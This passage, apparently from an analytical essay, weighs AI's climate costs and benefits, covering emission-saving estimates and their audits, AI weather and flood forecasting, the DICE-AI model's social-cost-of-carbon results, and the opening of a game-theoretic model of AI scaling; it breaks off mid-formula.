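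The model also leaves out the turbine shortage, flexible data centers, and the gas plants that developers build on their own sites. The turbine shortage would lead to less new gas capacity than the model projects, and on-site plants would lead to more. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) found that higher data center demand changes the grid's capacity very little through 2030 and much more in the 2030s, partly because of turbine shortages and the backlog of plants waiting to connect. Until then, most of the extra electricity has to come from running existing plants more.

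## What AI gives back in lower emissions and better adaptation

AI can offset some of the damage its electricity use causes. Each ton of emissions it helps people avoid is worth the social cost of carbon (SCC). The value of adaptation depends on the losses it prevents, for example when a flood warning gives a family time to leave.

### Estimates of the emissions AI could save

In *AI and climate change*, the IEA calculated that existing AI tools could save 1.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, the more cautious of two prominent estimates from 2025. Better routes and smoother driving, for example, cut a vehicle's energy use by 5 to 10 percent, and AI control of heating and cooling saves about 10 percent of a building's energy.

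*AI for energy optimisation and innovation* explains how the agency estimated a total from such examples. Its analysts scaled up case studies of AI tools already in use to whole sectors. They assumed that companies overcome most obstacles to adoption but not all, since some regions will still lack digital infrastructure. They left out future inventions.

The 1.4 billion tons equal about 4 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel in 2024, and three to four times what the IEA expected all data centers to emit in 2035. But the agency warned that nothing under way would bring about such wide adoption, and that without it the effect could be marginal.

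The larger estimate, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons a year by 2035, comes from Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*. It covers only three sectors, which together cause nearly half of global emissions:

| Sector | What AI does in the estimate | Saving in 2035 (billion tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Raises the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20 percent | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes substitutes tastier and, in the top case, as cheap as the real thing | 0.9 to 3.0 |
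| Cars and other light vehicles | Increases ride sharing, cheapens batteries, finds better sites for chargers | 0.5 to 0.6 |

For each clean product, the researchers scored how affordable, attractive and accessible it is. They used the history of similar technologies to convert each score into a market share, then raised the scores to reflect what AI might do. They based the emissions saving on the difference between the 2035 market shares with and without AI, plus an allowance for AI making solar farms, wind farms and cars more efficient.

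The results therefore depend heavily on the researchers' judgment of how far AI will raise each score. Meat and dairy substitutes reach 8 to 14 percent of the market without AI, and 27 to 50 percent within about a decade in the most ambitious case. In that case, the substitutes account for more than half of the 5.4 billion tons.

The electricity figure also looks high. If each extra megawatt-hour of wind or solar power avoided 0.75 tons of emissions from coal and gas plants, saving 1.8 billion tons would take about 2,400 terawatt-hours, five times what all data centers used in 2025. A solar farm's output depends mostly on the sun, so AI can recover only the power lost to breakdowns, crowded power lines and poor forecasts, which in most countries is well below 20 percent of output.

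Stern and colleagues compare these savings with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tons of emissions from all data centers in 2035. The savings would exceed those emissions even if nobody ate less meat. But the comparison leaves out rebound effects and any uses of AI that raise emissions. Outsiders can't easily check it, because Systemiq, a consulting firm that worked on the study, keeps the data private.

Economic growth from AI could cancel much of the energy it saves. In its 2026 update, the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could cut the world's final energy use by about 3 percent by 2035, if companies overcome the barriers to using them. It also estimated that growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in the same year. Ye, Tol and Wang calculated in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* that even if AI speeds up growth only modestly, its applications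 would have to cut the world's emissions per dollar of output by about 28 percent to offset all the emissions AI adds.

### How much of the saving anyone has measured

Nobody has measured savings close to these totals. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), an audit for environmental campaign groups, covers 154 claims that AI cuts emissions, taken from eight publications by the IEA, Google, Microsoft and Stern's team. Only 26 percent cited a published academic paper, while 29 percent cited corporate publications and 36 percent cited nothing.

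Joshi also traced some of the citations to their origin. Google's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030 came from a 2021 blog post in which the consulting firm BCG extrapolated from its experience with clients. *AI and the Net-Zero Journey* (2025), a study of energy scenarios, also draws on BCG's estimates for AI's carbon benefits.

Google compared 6 million tons of avoided emissions with the 1,000 tons emitted by running its solar mapping tool. But the 6 million tons were all the emissions avoided by the rooftop panels, including panels that owners would have installed without the tool. Crediting AI properly would require estimating how many panels were installed because of the tool.

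The audit counts claims and doesn't measure emissions reductions, and a claim without a citation can still be true. Joshi accepts that some of the cited papers report real, measured reductions. The evidence therefore shows that AI can save energy in a particular factory or building, but it doesn't support a total reduction in the billions of tons.

AI can also raise emissions by making fossil fuels cheaper to produce. Oil and gas companies were among the first to use it, including to interpret underground surveys, and the IEA reports that their supercomputing capacity has grown by almost 70 percent a year. *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026) describes a *Nature* study that found these "enabled emissions" could exceed those from data centers. Some of the extra oil and gas would replace what other producers would have sold, so the net effect is smaller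 than the emissions from burning all of it.

### How AI forecasts weather and floods

The evidence for adaptation is stronger, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. Conventional weather models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move, which takes a supercomputer. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records instead. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, on a grid with points about 28 kilometers apart, and predicts its state six hours ahead. Repeating this step 40 times, with each prediction used as input to the next, gives a ten-day forecast.

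In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) tested GraphCast on weather from after its training period. It was more accurate than the best conventional model on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and days ahead. Each forecast took less than a minute on one chip.

GraphCast produces a single forecast, which tends to smooth out extremes when the future is uncertain. Its 2024 successor, GenCast, generates 50 or more possible forecasts, so forecasters can estimate how likely a storm is. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025 and estimates that each AI forecast uses about a thousandth as much energy as a conventional one. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of storm tracks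 had less than half the average error of the US government's main global model.

AI weather models do worse on weather unlike anything in their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that a conventional model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. That is a serious weakness for adaptation, because a warming climate keeps breaking records. AI models also depend on conventional ones, which supply their training data and usually the starting conditions for each forecast.

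Google's flood model uses recent rain, the weather forecast and facts about the land that drains into a river, such as its size, slope and soil, to predict how much water the river will carry. Google trained it on records from 5,680 river gauges, from which it learned how different kinds of land respond to rain. It can therefore forecast rivers that have no gauge, which are common in poor countries. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* that the model's forecasts five days ahead were at least as reliable as the leading global system's estimates for the same day. Stern and colleagues report that Google sends alerts in more than 80 countries.

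For farmers, the most useful forecast is often the start date of the rainy season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The best evidence that farmers act on such forecasts comes from an experiment in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) found that farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on seed and other supplies. The experiment's forecast didn't come from an AI weather model, so the results show what accurate monsoon forecasts can do in general.

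### What a better forecast is worth

A forecast has value only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a shop owner can spend $10,000 to move stock upstairs and avoid $100,000 of damage if the river floods, which it does in five of 100 rainy weeks. Without a forecast, the owner does best to leave the stock where it is and lose $500,000, since moving it every week would cost $1 million.

A conventional forecast catches three of the five floods and gives six false alarms. The owner spends $90,000 on moving stock and loses $200,000 in the two missed floods, for a total of $290,000. An AI forecast that catches four floods and gives four false alarms reduces the total to $180,000. This saves the owner $320,000 compared with having no forecast, but the conventional forecast already saves $210,000, so the AI forecast is worth an additional $110,000.

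If half the shop owners along the river never receive the warning or don't trust it, the average gain falls by half. Stern and colleagues write that Google's alerts allow people to avoid flood damage, which they put at $50 billion a year, but some of that damage is unavoidable because nobody can move a house or a field of rice in five days.

Economists have estimated the value of better forecasts from how people responded to past ones. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) finds that improvements since 2007 cut the total cost of a major US hurricane by 19 percent, or $5 billion on average. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) estimates that making everyday US temperature forecasts 50 percent more accurate would prevent 2,200 deaths a year. Nearly all the forecast improvements studied came before AI forecasting, so neither figure measures a benefit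 of AI. But they suggest that the gains from AI could be large in rich countries, where almost everyone gets a forecast and most people can afford to act on it.

#### Where the 15 percent figure comes from

A widely quoted estimate is that AI could prevent up to 15 percent of losses from natural disasters. It comes from *AI for Infrastructure Resilience*, published in 2025 by Deloitte, a consulting firm that sells AI services. Deloitte projected that AI could save $70 billion a year in direct disaster costs by 2050, or 15 percent of the losses expected by then. Those losses would be about $470 billion a year, more than twice the recent average of roughly $200 billion.

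The 15 percent reduction in infrastructure damage is a projection for 2050, not a measured result, and it assumes that governments and companies invest widely in AI. It includes AI that helps engineers plan and maintain structures and helps crews respond and rebuild, so it is not the value of better forecasts. Multiplying it by today's losses or by all climate damage would be a mistake.

If Deloitte's estimate were reliable, the annual saving would be nearly the same as the climate damage from data centers in 2035. The IEA expects them to emit about 350 million tons that year, which would cause about $67 billion of damage at the EPA's estimate of $190 a ton.

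### Whether the benefits need frontier models

Most of these benefits come from small, specialized models. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, according to its team. Assuming roughly 200 watts a chip and the same overhead as Olmo 3, that is about 9,000 kilowatt-hours, a little less than an American home uses in a year. The final training runs for Olmo 3, a small language model, used more than 200 times as much. Experiments before the final run would add to both totals.

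The savings that the IEA and Stern estimate also rely mostly on specialized tools, such as programs that predict wind output or plan routes. Even the scientific breakthroughs that Stern and colleagues mention came from specialized models. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and GNoME predicts which crystals could exist.

In Joshi's audit, 97 percent of the claimed benefits came from what Joshi calls traditional AI, and only four of the 154 claims involved general-purpose chatbots. This is partly because Joshi counts a language model with a narrow task, such as answering questions about climate reports, as traditional. But the difference in energy use is large under any definition. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded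 the nonprofit Climate Change AI, concludes that society can have the AI that helps the climate without the AI that uses most of the energy.

If that is right, only the extra benefits of larger models count in favor of building them, so the benefits of flood forecasts and efficient buildings can't justify larger chatbots.

General models could bring further benefits by speeding up the deployment of AI. In the IEA's 2026 survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI. A utility without programmers can't install a specialized forecasting tool, but a general model can write the software that connects the tool to the utility's records. One of the four chatbot claims in Joshi's audit was Microsoft's statement that its coding assistant helps developers work up to 55 percent faster. Microsoft gave no evidence that this had cut emissions, but faster coding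 would help with the skills barrier. It would help less with other obstacles, such as closed data. Only 10 percent of the world's electricity use is covered by policies that require open electricity data.

General models could also speed up research. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emission cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 depend on technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. Perovskites are a family of materials that could make solar panels cheaper, but scientists have made less than 0.01 percent of the possible ones. An AI that can plan experiments and interpret the results might search the rest much faster. In Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an investor made a similar case and urged climate technology companies to embrace AI.

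Energy technologies have taken more than 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market. If AI halved both periods, a material invented in 2027 would go on sale around 2042 and reach the mass market around 2052. Speeding up factories, permits and construction matters at least as much for the climate as speeding up discovery.

General models would need to increase AI's emissions savings only slightly to offset their own emissions. Xie and colleagues projected that AI-oriented data centers would emit 69 million tons in 2030, which is 5 percent of the IEA's 1.4 billion tons of savings. General models would cover those emissions if they raised adoption enough to increase the savings by the same 5 percent. If companies remain slow to adopt AI and the savings are only a tenth as large, general models would have to increase them by half. They would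 also have to offset the emissions from any economic growth they cause.

Frontier models are improving quickly and may well pass this test eventually, but there is little sign that they have yet. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verified cut in emissions. Most of the new computing power also goes to work other than climate, so a government that wants the climate benefits could pay for them directly. It could open its electricity data, train utility staff or buy computing time for climate research, all for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier data center.

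### When the emissions and the savings arrive

Yassine Charabi, a geographer, simulated the delay between AI's emissions and its savings in a study published in *Communications Earth & Environment* in 2026. The model combined forecasts of data center growth and electricity use with the emissions from making chips, how often operators replace equipment and the carbon intensity of grids. Charabi ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, as Antipov (2026) reported for the Russian news site SecurityLab.

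In the fastest growth scenario, AI emits more than it saves for almost ten years, a period Charabi calls the carbon valley. The savings don't match the emissions until the end of 2031, by which time AI has added about 2.85 billion tons to the atmosphere. Each year of delay in using AI to clean up industry adds about another 0.45 billion tons.

If 2.85 billion tons of AI's emissions have not yet been offset in 2031, that is the year when yearly savings first match yearly emissions, and the earlier emissions still have to be offset. News coverage can make it sound as if this has already happened by then. Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026), for instance, describes the total as what AI adds before savings "begin to outweigh" its footprint. With the IEA's 1.4 billion tons of savings and 350 million tons of data center emissions a year, offsetting the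 total would take less than three more years. If savings exceeded emissions by only 100 million tons a year, it would take about 28 years.

The total of 2.85 billion tons looks too high for AI alone. It averages 285 million tons a year over ten years, after subtracting savings. The IEA put the emissions of all the world's data centers at about 180 million tons in 2024, and Xie and colleagues attributed only about 20 million tons to AI sites. Making the chips and buildings adds to these figures, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. The IMF economists' total was about as high per year, but it included emissions from the economic growth that AI causes.

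Running the model 10,000 times shows how the result changes with the inputs, but not whether the savings will happen, because the simulation assumes that AI eventually cuts emissions in other industries. The 0.45 billion tons lost to each year of delay is almost a third of what the IEA thinks AI could save with wide adoption. If companies adopt AI as slowly as the agency fears, there may be no break-even year.

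Charabi's point about timing doesn't depend on the totals. In *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, a post about the study, the research team explains that a ton emitted today uses up part of the carbon budget at once, while the savings may arrive only later. The carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit. The team doesn't oppose AI but wants clean power to grow as fast as data centers do.

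A delay between emitting carbon and avoiding emissions matters less when both are valued at the social cost of carbon (SCC). The EPA's estimate rises from $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 to about $230 for a ton emitted in 2030, which is worth about $189 in 2020 when discounted at 2 percent a year. Avoiding a ton in 2030 therefore makes up for almost all of the damage from emitting one in 2020, as long as the saving happens.

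That result assumes that damage builds up smoothly, and the EPA's estimate leaves out most of the harm that can't be undone. MIT researcher John Sterman raises this objection. Savings from AI must wait for inventions to move from the laboratory to pilot projects, raise money and spread around the world, and in the meantime, as MIT Sloan quotes him, "Greenland and Antarctica aren't going to magically re-freeze." The risk that the savings never arrive is a bigger problem than the wait. An even chance that AI will avoid a ton of emissions in 2030 is worth about $95 today, half the damage from the ton already emitted.

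## How AI growth changes the cost of a ton of carbon

The social cost of carbon (SCC) behind these comparisons comes from forecasts that treat AI as one source of economic growth among many. If AI makes the world economy much larger, a ton emitted today will do its harm in a hotter world, where there is more to damage and the people who bear the loss are richer. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, the economists Ye, Tol and Wang estimated how much this would change the SCC by adding AI to DICE, the best-known economic model of climate change.

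### How DICE works

DICE is an integrated assessment model, meaning that one set of equations covers the economy, emissions, warming and damage. The Yale economist William Nordhaus built the first version around 1990, and the current one, DICE-2023, comes from Barrage and Nordhaus's *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2024). The model treats the world as a single economy and moves forward in five-year steps. In each step, workers and capital, such as machines and buildings, produce output, production causes emissions, emissions warm the climate, and warming destroys part of the output. An imaginary planner divides the rest among consumption, new capital and emission cuts to maximize well-being over all generations, with later well-being counting for less.

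Damage grows with the square of the temperature rise above the preindustrial level, so an extra tenth of a degree costs about 0.14 percent of output at 2°C and 0.29 percent at 4.2°C. At 3°C, total damage comes to 3.1 percent of output. Published studies account for 1.6 points of that and tipping points for 1 point. Barrage and Nordhaus added the remaining 0.5 points on their own judgment, for harms that nobody has quantified well.

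The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the well-being lost from one more ton of emissions divided by the well-being gained from one more dollar of consumption, which gives a value in dollars per ton. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) sets out this definition formally. The SCC depends on the policy in force, because a ton does more harm in a world that will get hotter anyway. DICE represents current policy as an average worldwide carbon price of $6 a ton in 2020 that rises 2.5 percent a year, reaching only about $43 in 2100.

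### What DICE-AI adds

Ye, Tol and Wang added an AI sector to the model, with $0.95 trillion of capital and 0.3 percent of the world's workers in 2020, and let the planner choose how much to invest in it. In their version, AI speeds up growth by raising productivity and by automating tasks so that capital does more of the work. They also assume that productivity gains get harder to find as productivity rises, so the same amount of AI adds less and less to productivity.

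The third change concerns emissions, which now depend on how much capital the world has:

E = (1 − μ) × (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

K is ordinary capital and K_AI is AI capital. The two σ terms are the carbon emitted per year by a dollar of each type. AI capital starts at 0.23 kilograms per dollar, nearly twice as much as ordinary capital, but its emissions per dollar then fall faster until 2050. Ω is the share of emissions that AI's uses save at no extra cost, for example through better-run power grids. These savings reach about 3 billion tons in 2035, between the estimates from the IEA and Stern's team, and can never exceed 10 percent of emissions. μ is the share of emissions that climate policy cuts at a cost.

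The fourth change lets AI reduce the harm from a given amount of warming:

D = [0.58 + 0.42 × (0.95 / K_AI)^0.17] × 0.003467 × T²

D is damage as a share of output, T is warming in degrees Celsius, and 0.95 is AI capital in 2020, in trillions of dollars. In 2020 the bracket equals 1 and the formula is the same as in DICE. By 2050, when AI capital reaches $51.5 trillion under current policy, the bracket falls to 0.79, so 3°C of warming would cost 2.5 percent of output instead of 3.1 percent. In the formula, AI can remove at most 42 percent of the damage. That limit comes from an assumption that unlimited AI would halve the damage in some sectors, such as farming and health, and do nothing in others. Accurate flood and weather forecasts make some reduction plausible, but nobody has measured a reduction like this one.

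### Two futures for AI

In the modest case, AI affects growth about as much as computers and the internet did, and in the fast case it sets off something like an industrial revolution. All but the last two rows of the table assume current climate policy. The gain from AI is the permanent percentage increase in consumption that would make people as well off as AI would.

| | No AI | Modest AI growth | Fast AI growth |
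|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth per person by 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tons) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Gain from AI before climate costs | | 7.6% | 87% |
| Share of gain lost to climate costs | | 21% | 27% |
| Share lost with an optimal carbon tax | | 3.64% | 1.14% |
| Share lost with a 2°C limit | | 10.6% | 2.98% |

AI therefore adds 0.1°C of warming in the modest case, where climate costs offset about a fifth of the gains, and 0.8°C in the fast case, where they offset about a quarter. The optimal carbon tax is the one that maximizes total well-being. The optimal-tax row looks slightly too good compared with the 2°C row, because it counts only the damage from extra warming, while the 2°C row also counts the cost of the extra emission cuts.

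In the modest case, the larger economy adds more emissions than AI's own capital, though most of the public argument is about the electricity that AI uses. By 2100 the larger economy adds 12.8 billion tons a year and AI's capital adds 9.9 billion, while AI's uses save about 8 billion. In the fast case, the larger economy adds 21.2 billion tons and AI's capital adds 40.4 billion, while AI's uses save about 12 billion. Even if every data center ran on carbon-free power and manufacturers made the chips without emissions, AI would still raise yearly emissions by about 5 billion tons in the modest case and 13 billion in the fast one.

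Under current policy, reversing that result would take a 28 percent cut in emissions per dollar of output in the modest case and a 90 percent cut in the fast one. Ye, Tol and Wang compare the first cut to the whole world going from Cambodia's carbon intensity to Greece's, and the second to going from Pakistan's to Sweden's. Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, took 4 years to make a cut of the first size and 26 years to make one of the second. The 28 percent follows from the tons above, since AI adds 22.7 billion to what would otherwise be 61.8 billion. The same calculation for the fast case gives only 50 percent in 2100, so the 90 percent probably also reflects growth after that date, or the extra AI that would be worth building in a cleaner economy.

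New inventions may help the climate less than expected. Walsh describes a simulation in which MIT's John Sterman assumed AI would halve the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster, but it replaced wind and solar farms as well as coal and gas plants, so the climate benefit was negligible.

### The SCC with and without AI

Under current policy, modest AI growth lowers the SCC and fast growth raises it. The figures are in 2019 dollars per ton emitted in the year shown:

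| | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $84 | $166 | $492 |
| Modest AI growth | $61 | $126 | $376 |
| Modest, if AI doesn't help adaptation | $83 | $171 | $531 |
| Fast AI growth | $105 | $396 | $4,239 |
| Fast, if AI doesn't help adaptation | $118 | $425 | $4,107 |

The paper's discussion gives $425 and $4,107 as the main results for fast growth, but its table lists them for the run without adaptation. The results with and without adaptation differ little because adaptation has little effect once warming passes 4°C.

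Adaptation accounts for the whole fall in the social cost of carbon (SCC) in the modest case. Without adaptation, the SCC in 2025 is $83, almost the same as with no AI. Anyone who cites DICE-AI to argue for a lower SCC is therefore relying on its 42 percent adaptation assumption.

Two effects of growth push up the social cost of carbon (SCC). Damage is a share of output, so the same warming costs more dollars in a larger economy. A larger economy also emits more, which makes the world hotter and each additional ton more harmful.

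Growth also affects discounting, which pushes the other way. Under the Ramsey rule, with the 1.1 percent pure time preference and elasticity of 1.35 that Ye, Tol and Wang chose, growth of 1.8 percent a year gives a discount rate of about 3.5 percent, while growth of 4.1 percent gives 6.6 percent. If a ton emitted now does $1,000 of damage in 50 years under 1.8 percent growth, that damage is worth $176 today. Under 4.1 percent growth, the economy is about three times as large in 50 years, so the same warming does about $3,060 of damage, but that is worth only $123 today. Faster growth by itself lowers the present SCC whenever the elasticity is above 1. Fast AI growth raises the SCC under current policy only because it causes so much more warming.

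The same reasoning makes the $4,239 for 2100 less startling, because people will be much richer by then in the fast case. If growth averages 3 percent a year until 2100, they will have about nine times today's income, and a cost of $4,239 to them will count the same as a cost of about $94 today.

### The best carbon tax

If governments charge the tax that makes well-being highest, the tax equals the SCC. The table gives this optimal tax, and the SCC when policy must also keep warming below 2°C:

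| | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal tax, no AI | $69 | $132 | $356 |
| Optimal tax, modest AI growth | $53 | $105 | $291 |
| Optimal tax, fast AI growth | $36 | $105 | $557 |
| 2°C limit, no AI | $105 | $222 | $524 |
| 2°C limit, modest AI growth | $98 | $226 | $521 |
| 2°C limit, fast AI growth | $171 | $677 | $481 |

With fast AI growth, the optimal carbon tax starts at about half its level without AI and ends more than 50 percent above it. Because the tax prevents the worst warming, the discounting effect dominates at first, and it makes sense to leave more of the cost to future people, who will be much richer. By 2100 the optimal policy cuts emissions to zero, while without AI 23 percent would remain.

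On that path, the world warms by 3.3°C this century, compared with 2.6°C without AI. Anyone who thinks DICE understates the damage at 3°C has reason to reject that path. Under a 2°C limit, the near-term conclusion reverses. The SCC in 2050 is three times as high with fast AI growth as without AI, because a bigger economy has to stop emitting sooner to stay within the limit.

### Why climate policy raises AI investment

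In DICE-AI, stricter climate policy raises the optimal investment in AI, even though AI capital is carbon-heavy. Under current policy, optimal AI investment in 2100 is 3.3 percent of world output in the modest case and 5.1 percent in the fast case. If policy keeps warming below 2°C, those shares rise to 3.7 and 12.7 percent. Ye, Tol and Wang explain that warming destroys part of what AI would help produce, so preventing it makes AI a better investment.

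I think that explanation is probably incomplete for the fast case.

Warming of 4.2°C reduces output by 6 percent before adaptation, compared with 1.4 percent at 2°C. That difference of less than 5 percentage points seems too small to cut the best level of AI investment by more than half. The rest of the cut may come from the planner accounting for the warming that AI capital causes. When climate policy is weak, building less AI is one of the few ways left to limit that warming, but with strong policy the planner no longer needs to hold AI investment back.

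Real companies don't hold back for this reason, because other people bear most of the damage. A carbon tax would raise their costs without removing any existing restraint. The result is therefore better evidence about how much AI the world should want than about how much companies would build under the tax. It still undercuts the claim that a government must choose between the two.

The planner also spends less on emission cuts for each dollar of AI investment when AI is more productive. In 2050, under the optimal tax, it spends 16 cents per dollar in the modest case and 3 cents in the fast case, even though total spending on cuts is higher in the fast case ($1.8 trillion a year against $1.0 trillion). This ratio depends mainly on how much AI is worth to the economy, and much less on how much it emits.

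### Which assumptions matter most

DICE-AI ties emissions to capital and has no separate energy sector, so it can't represent AI changing fuel prices or a data center switching from gas to solar power. Its starting figure for emissions per dollar of AI capital also looks high. The model uses 0.23 kilograms a year for 2020, while the one-gigawatt data center described earlier emits 0.06 to 0.08 kilograms a year per dollar of its cost. Counting manufacturing emissions would narrow that gap but probably not close it. In the fast case, AI capital causes 40 billion tons of emissions a year by 2100, which is more than the whole world now emits from burning fuel and is hard to take literally.

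But other models support the direction of the result. Walsh reports that in Sterman's simulator, which does represent energy supply, a world economy 25 percent larger raises warming in 2100 from 3.3 to 3.6°C. *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* reports scenarios that experts helped design, in which AI's effect on the world's total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2040 ranges from an 11 percent rise to a 1.4 percent fall, depending on AI growth and policy.

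A study covered in Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) models energy markets directly and includes AI's help in producing oil and gas. Across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI did not raise the productivity of fossil fuel production. Where emissions rose, the increase was three to 13 times the IEA's estimate of data centers' current emissions. Two of the study's leaders campaign against using AI to produce fossil fuels, and the model leaves out AI-driven breakthroughs in clean technology, the main way their conclusion could turn out to be wrong.

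#### Discounting

Ye, Tol and Wang keep pure time preference constant, but growth still changes the discount rate, as in the example above. DICE-2023 lets the discount rate decline over time to allow for uncertain growth. In Barrage and Nordhaus's runs, the SCC for 2025 is $58 at a constant discount rate of 4 percent and $207 at 2 percent. The 2006 Stern Review, a British government study, used a near-zero time preference. Using it in DICE-AI raises the optimal tax for 2025 from $53 to $118 with modest growth and from $36 to $76 with fast growth.

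People also disagree about how much the future matters, and a single discount rate doesn't reflect this. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) estimates the time preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculates an SCC for each person. The average is six times the SCC for a person with average preferences, because the most patient people put a very high value on avoiding distant damage. Whether a government should average people's SCCs this way is an ethical question, but it doesn't arise in a model with one representative household.

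#### Damage

Uncertainty about damage is even larger. Ye, Tol and Wang tried alternative assumptions, including one in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 2.1 percent and another in which warming slows growth itself, by about 0.6 percentage points a year at 3°C, so that losses accumulate. In the modest case, the optimal tax for 2025 is $29 under the first assumption and $599 under the second. Under current policy, climate costs in that case equal 5 percent of the gains from AI under the first assumption and 106 percent under the second, so AI would leave the world worse off under the second. With fast growth, the shares are 25 and 45 percent.

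*Balancing Growth in a Warming World* reaches a related conclusion with a different model. The best carbon price stays constant and doesn't change growth if climate damage is low. If damage is high, the best policy caps warming with a rising price, and the economy grows faster than it would with no policy. Published damage estimates fall on both sides of the threshold between these cases, so climate policy clearly helps growth only if the higher estimates are right.

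Barrage and Nordhaus warn that DICE's damage formula isn't well suited to warming above 4°C, where evidence is very limited. Under current policy, warming in the fast case passes 4°C by 2100 and later peaks at 6.9°C. Most of the harm behind the $4,239 figure happens above 4°C, so that figure is much less reliable than the ones for 2025.

#### Growth

The fast case assumes that AI will multiply economic growth about as much as past industrial revolutions did. Ye, Tol and Wang found that three such revolutions multiplied growth by between 2.1 and 2.5, and applied a similar factor to the 1.8 percent that DICE projects, which gives 4.1 percent in 2100. But the first revolution raised productivity growth in England only from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year, and the second raised world growth per person from 0.54 to 1.20 percent. A new technology could add to growth rather than multiply it. If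 AI added the same number of percentage points as each revolution did, growth in 2100 would be between 2.1 and 3.1 percent.

Many people who work on AI would say that growth in DICE-AI is too slow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says growth could reach 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30 percent is possible. Moll and Imas consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent for advanced economies. Their estimate still matches the growth rate in DICE-AI's fast case, and reaches it decades earlier.

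Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 and expected US growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050 if it happened. AI experts expected 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The data so far do little to settle the question. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity growth still appears small, but they finished most of their analysis in June, and AI has improved a good deal since.

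If the fast case has a 14 percent chance and the modest case 86 percent, the expected social cost of carbon under current policy is about $67 for 2025 and $164 for 2050, compared with $84 and $166 without AI. At those odds, AI gives a government little reason to change the value it puts on a ton of carbon today, and the discount rate and the damage estimate matter far more.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a much faster scenario, by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which growth climbs to 18 percent a year over two decades. At that rate the economy would become five times as large in ten years. It could easily afford to stop emitting, since DICE-2023 puts the cost of reaching zero emissions in 2100 at under 3 percent of output. But without a policy requiring it to stop, emissions could grow faster than in any run of DICE-AI. The SCC could rise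 or fall, because the discount rate would jump too. Growth might also raise energy use less than the model implies. CEMRACS's *Climate Mitigation amid Increased Energy Intensity following AI Adoption*, a 2026 research proposal, points out that if AI puts many people out of work, households may buy less and use less energy.

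## Why worse climate damage can speed up AI scaling

DICE-AI has a single planner who decides everything, from AI investment to emission cuts. In practice, governments influence how much clean power gets built, while companies decide how far to scale AI. Gui and Dai modeled this interaction as a game in 2026. They found that a worsening climate can lead a government to help AI grow even when fossil plants supply part of the extra electricity, because more capable AI may also reduce the harm from climate change.

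### How the game works

The government first chooses y, the clean electricity available to AI, in terawatt-hours a year. A single developer, representing the whole industry, then sees y and chooses a capability x between 0 (no AI) and 1 (the frontier).

Reaching capability x takes k × x^(1+α) of electricity. Here k is the amount needed at the frontier, and α sets how much faster electricity use grows than capability. Clean power costs less per unit than fossil power but runs out at y. The developer therefore uses the clean power first and buys the rest from fossil plants, which have no limit in the model. Customers pay θ × x^λ for the AI, so θ is the value of frontier AI and λ sets how fast value rises with capability. The developer's profit is:

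profit = θ × x^λ − [β × c_r + (1 − β) × c_f] × k × x^(1+α)

β is the clean share of the electricity, and c_r and c_f are the unit costs of clean and fossil power. The fossil share causes emissions E. The government then weighs this sum:

welfare = η × profit − ξ × (1 − b × x) × (d0 + E) − V(y)

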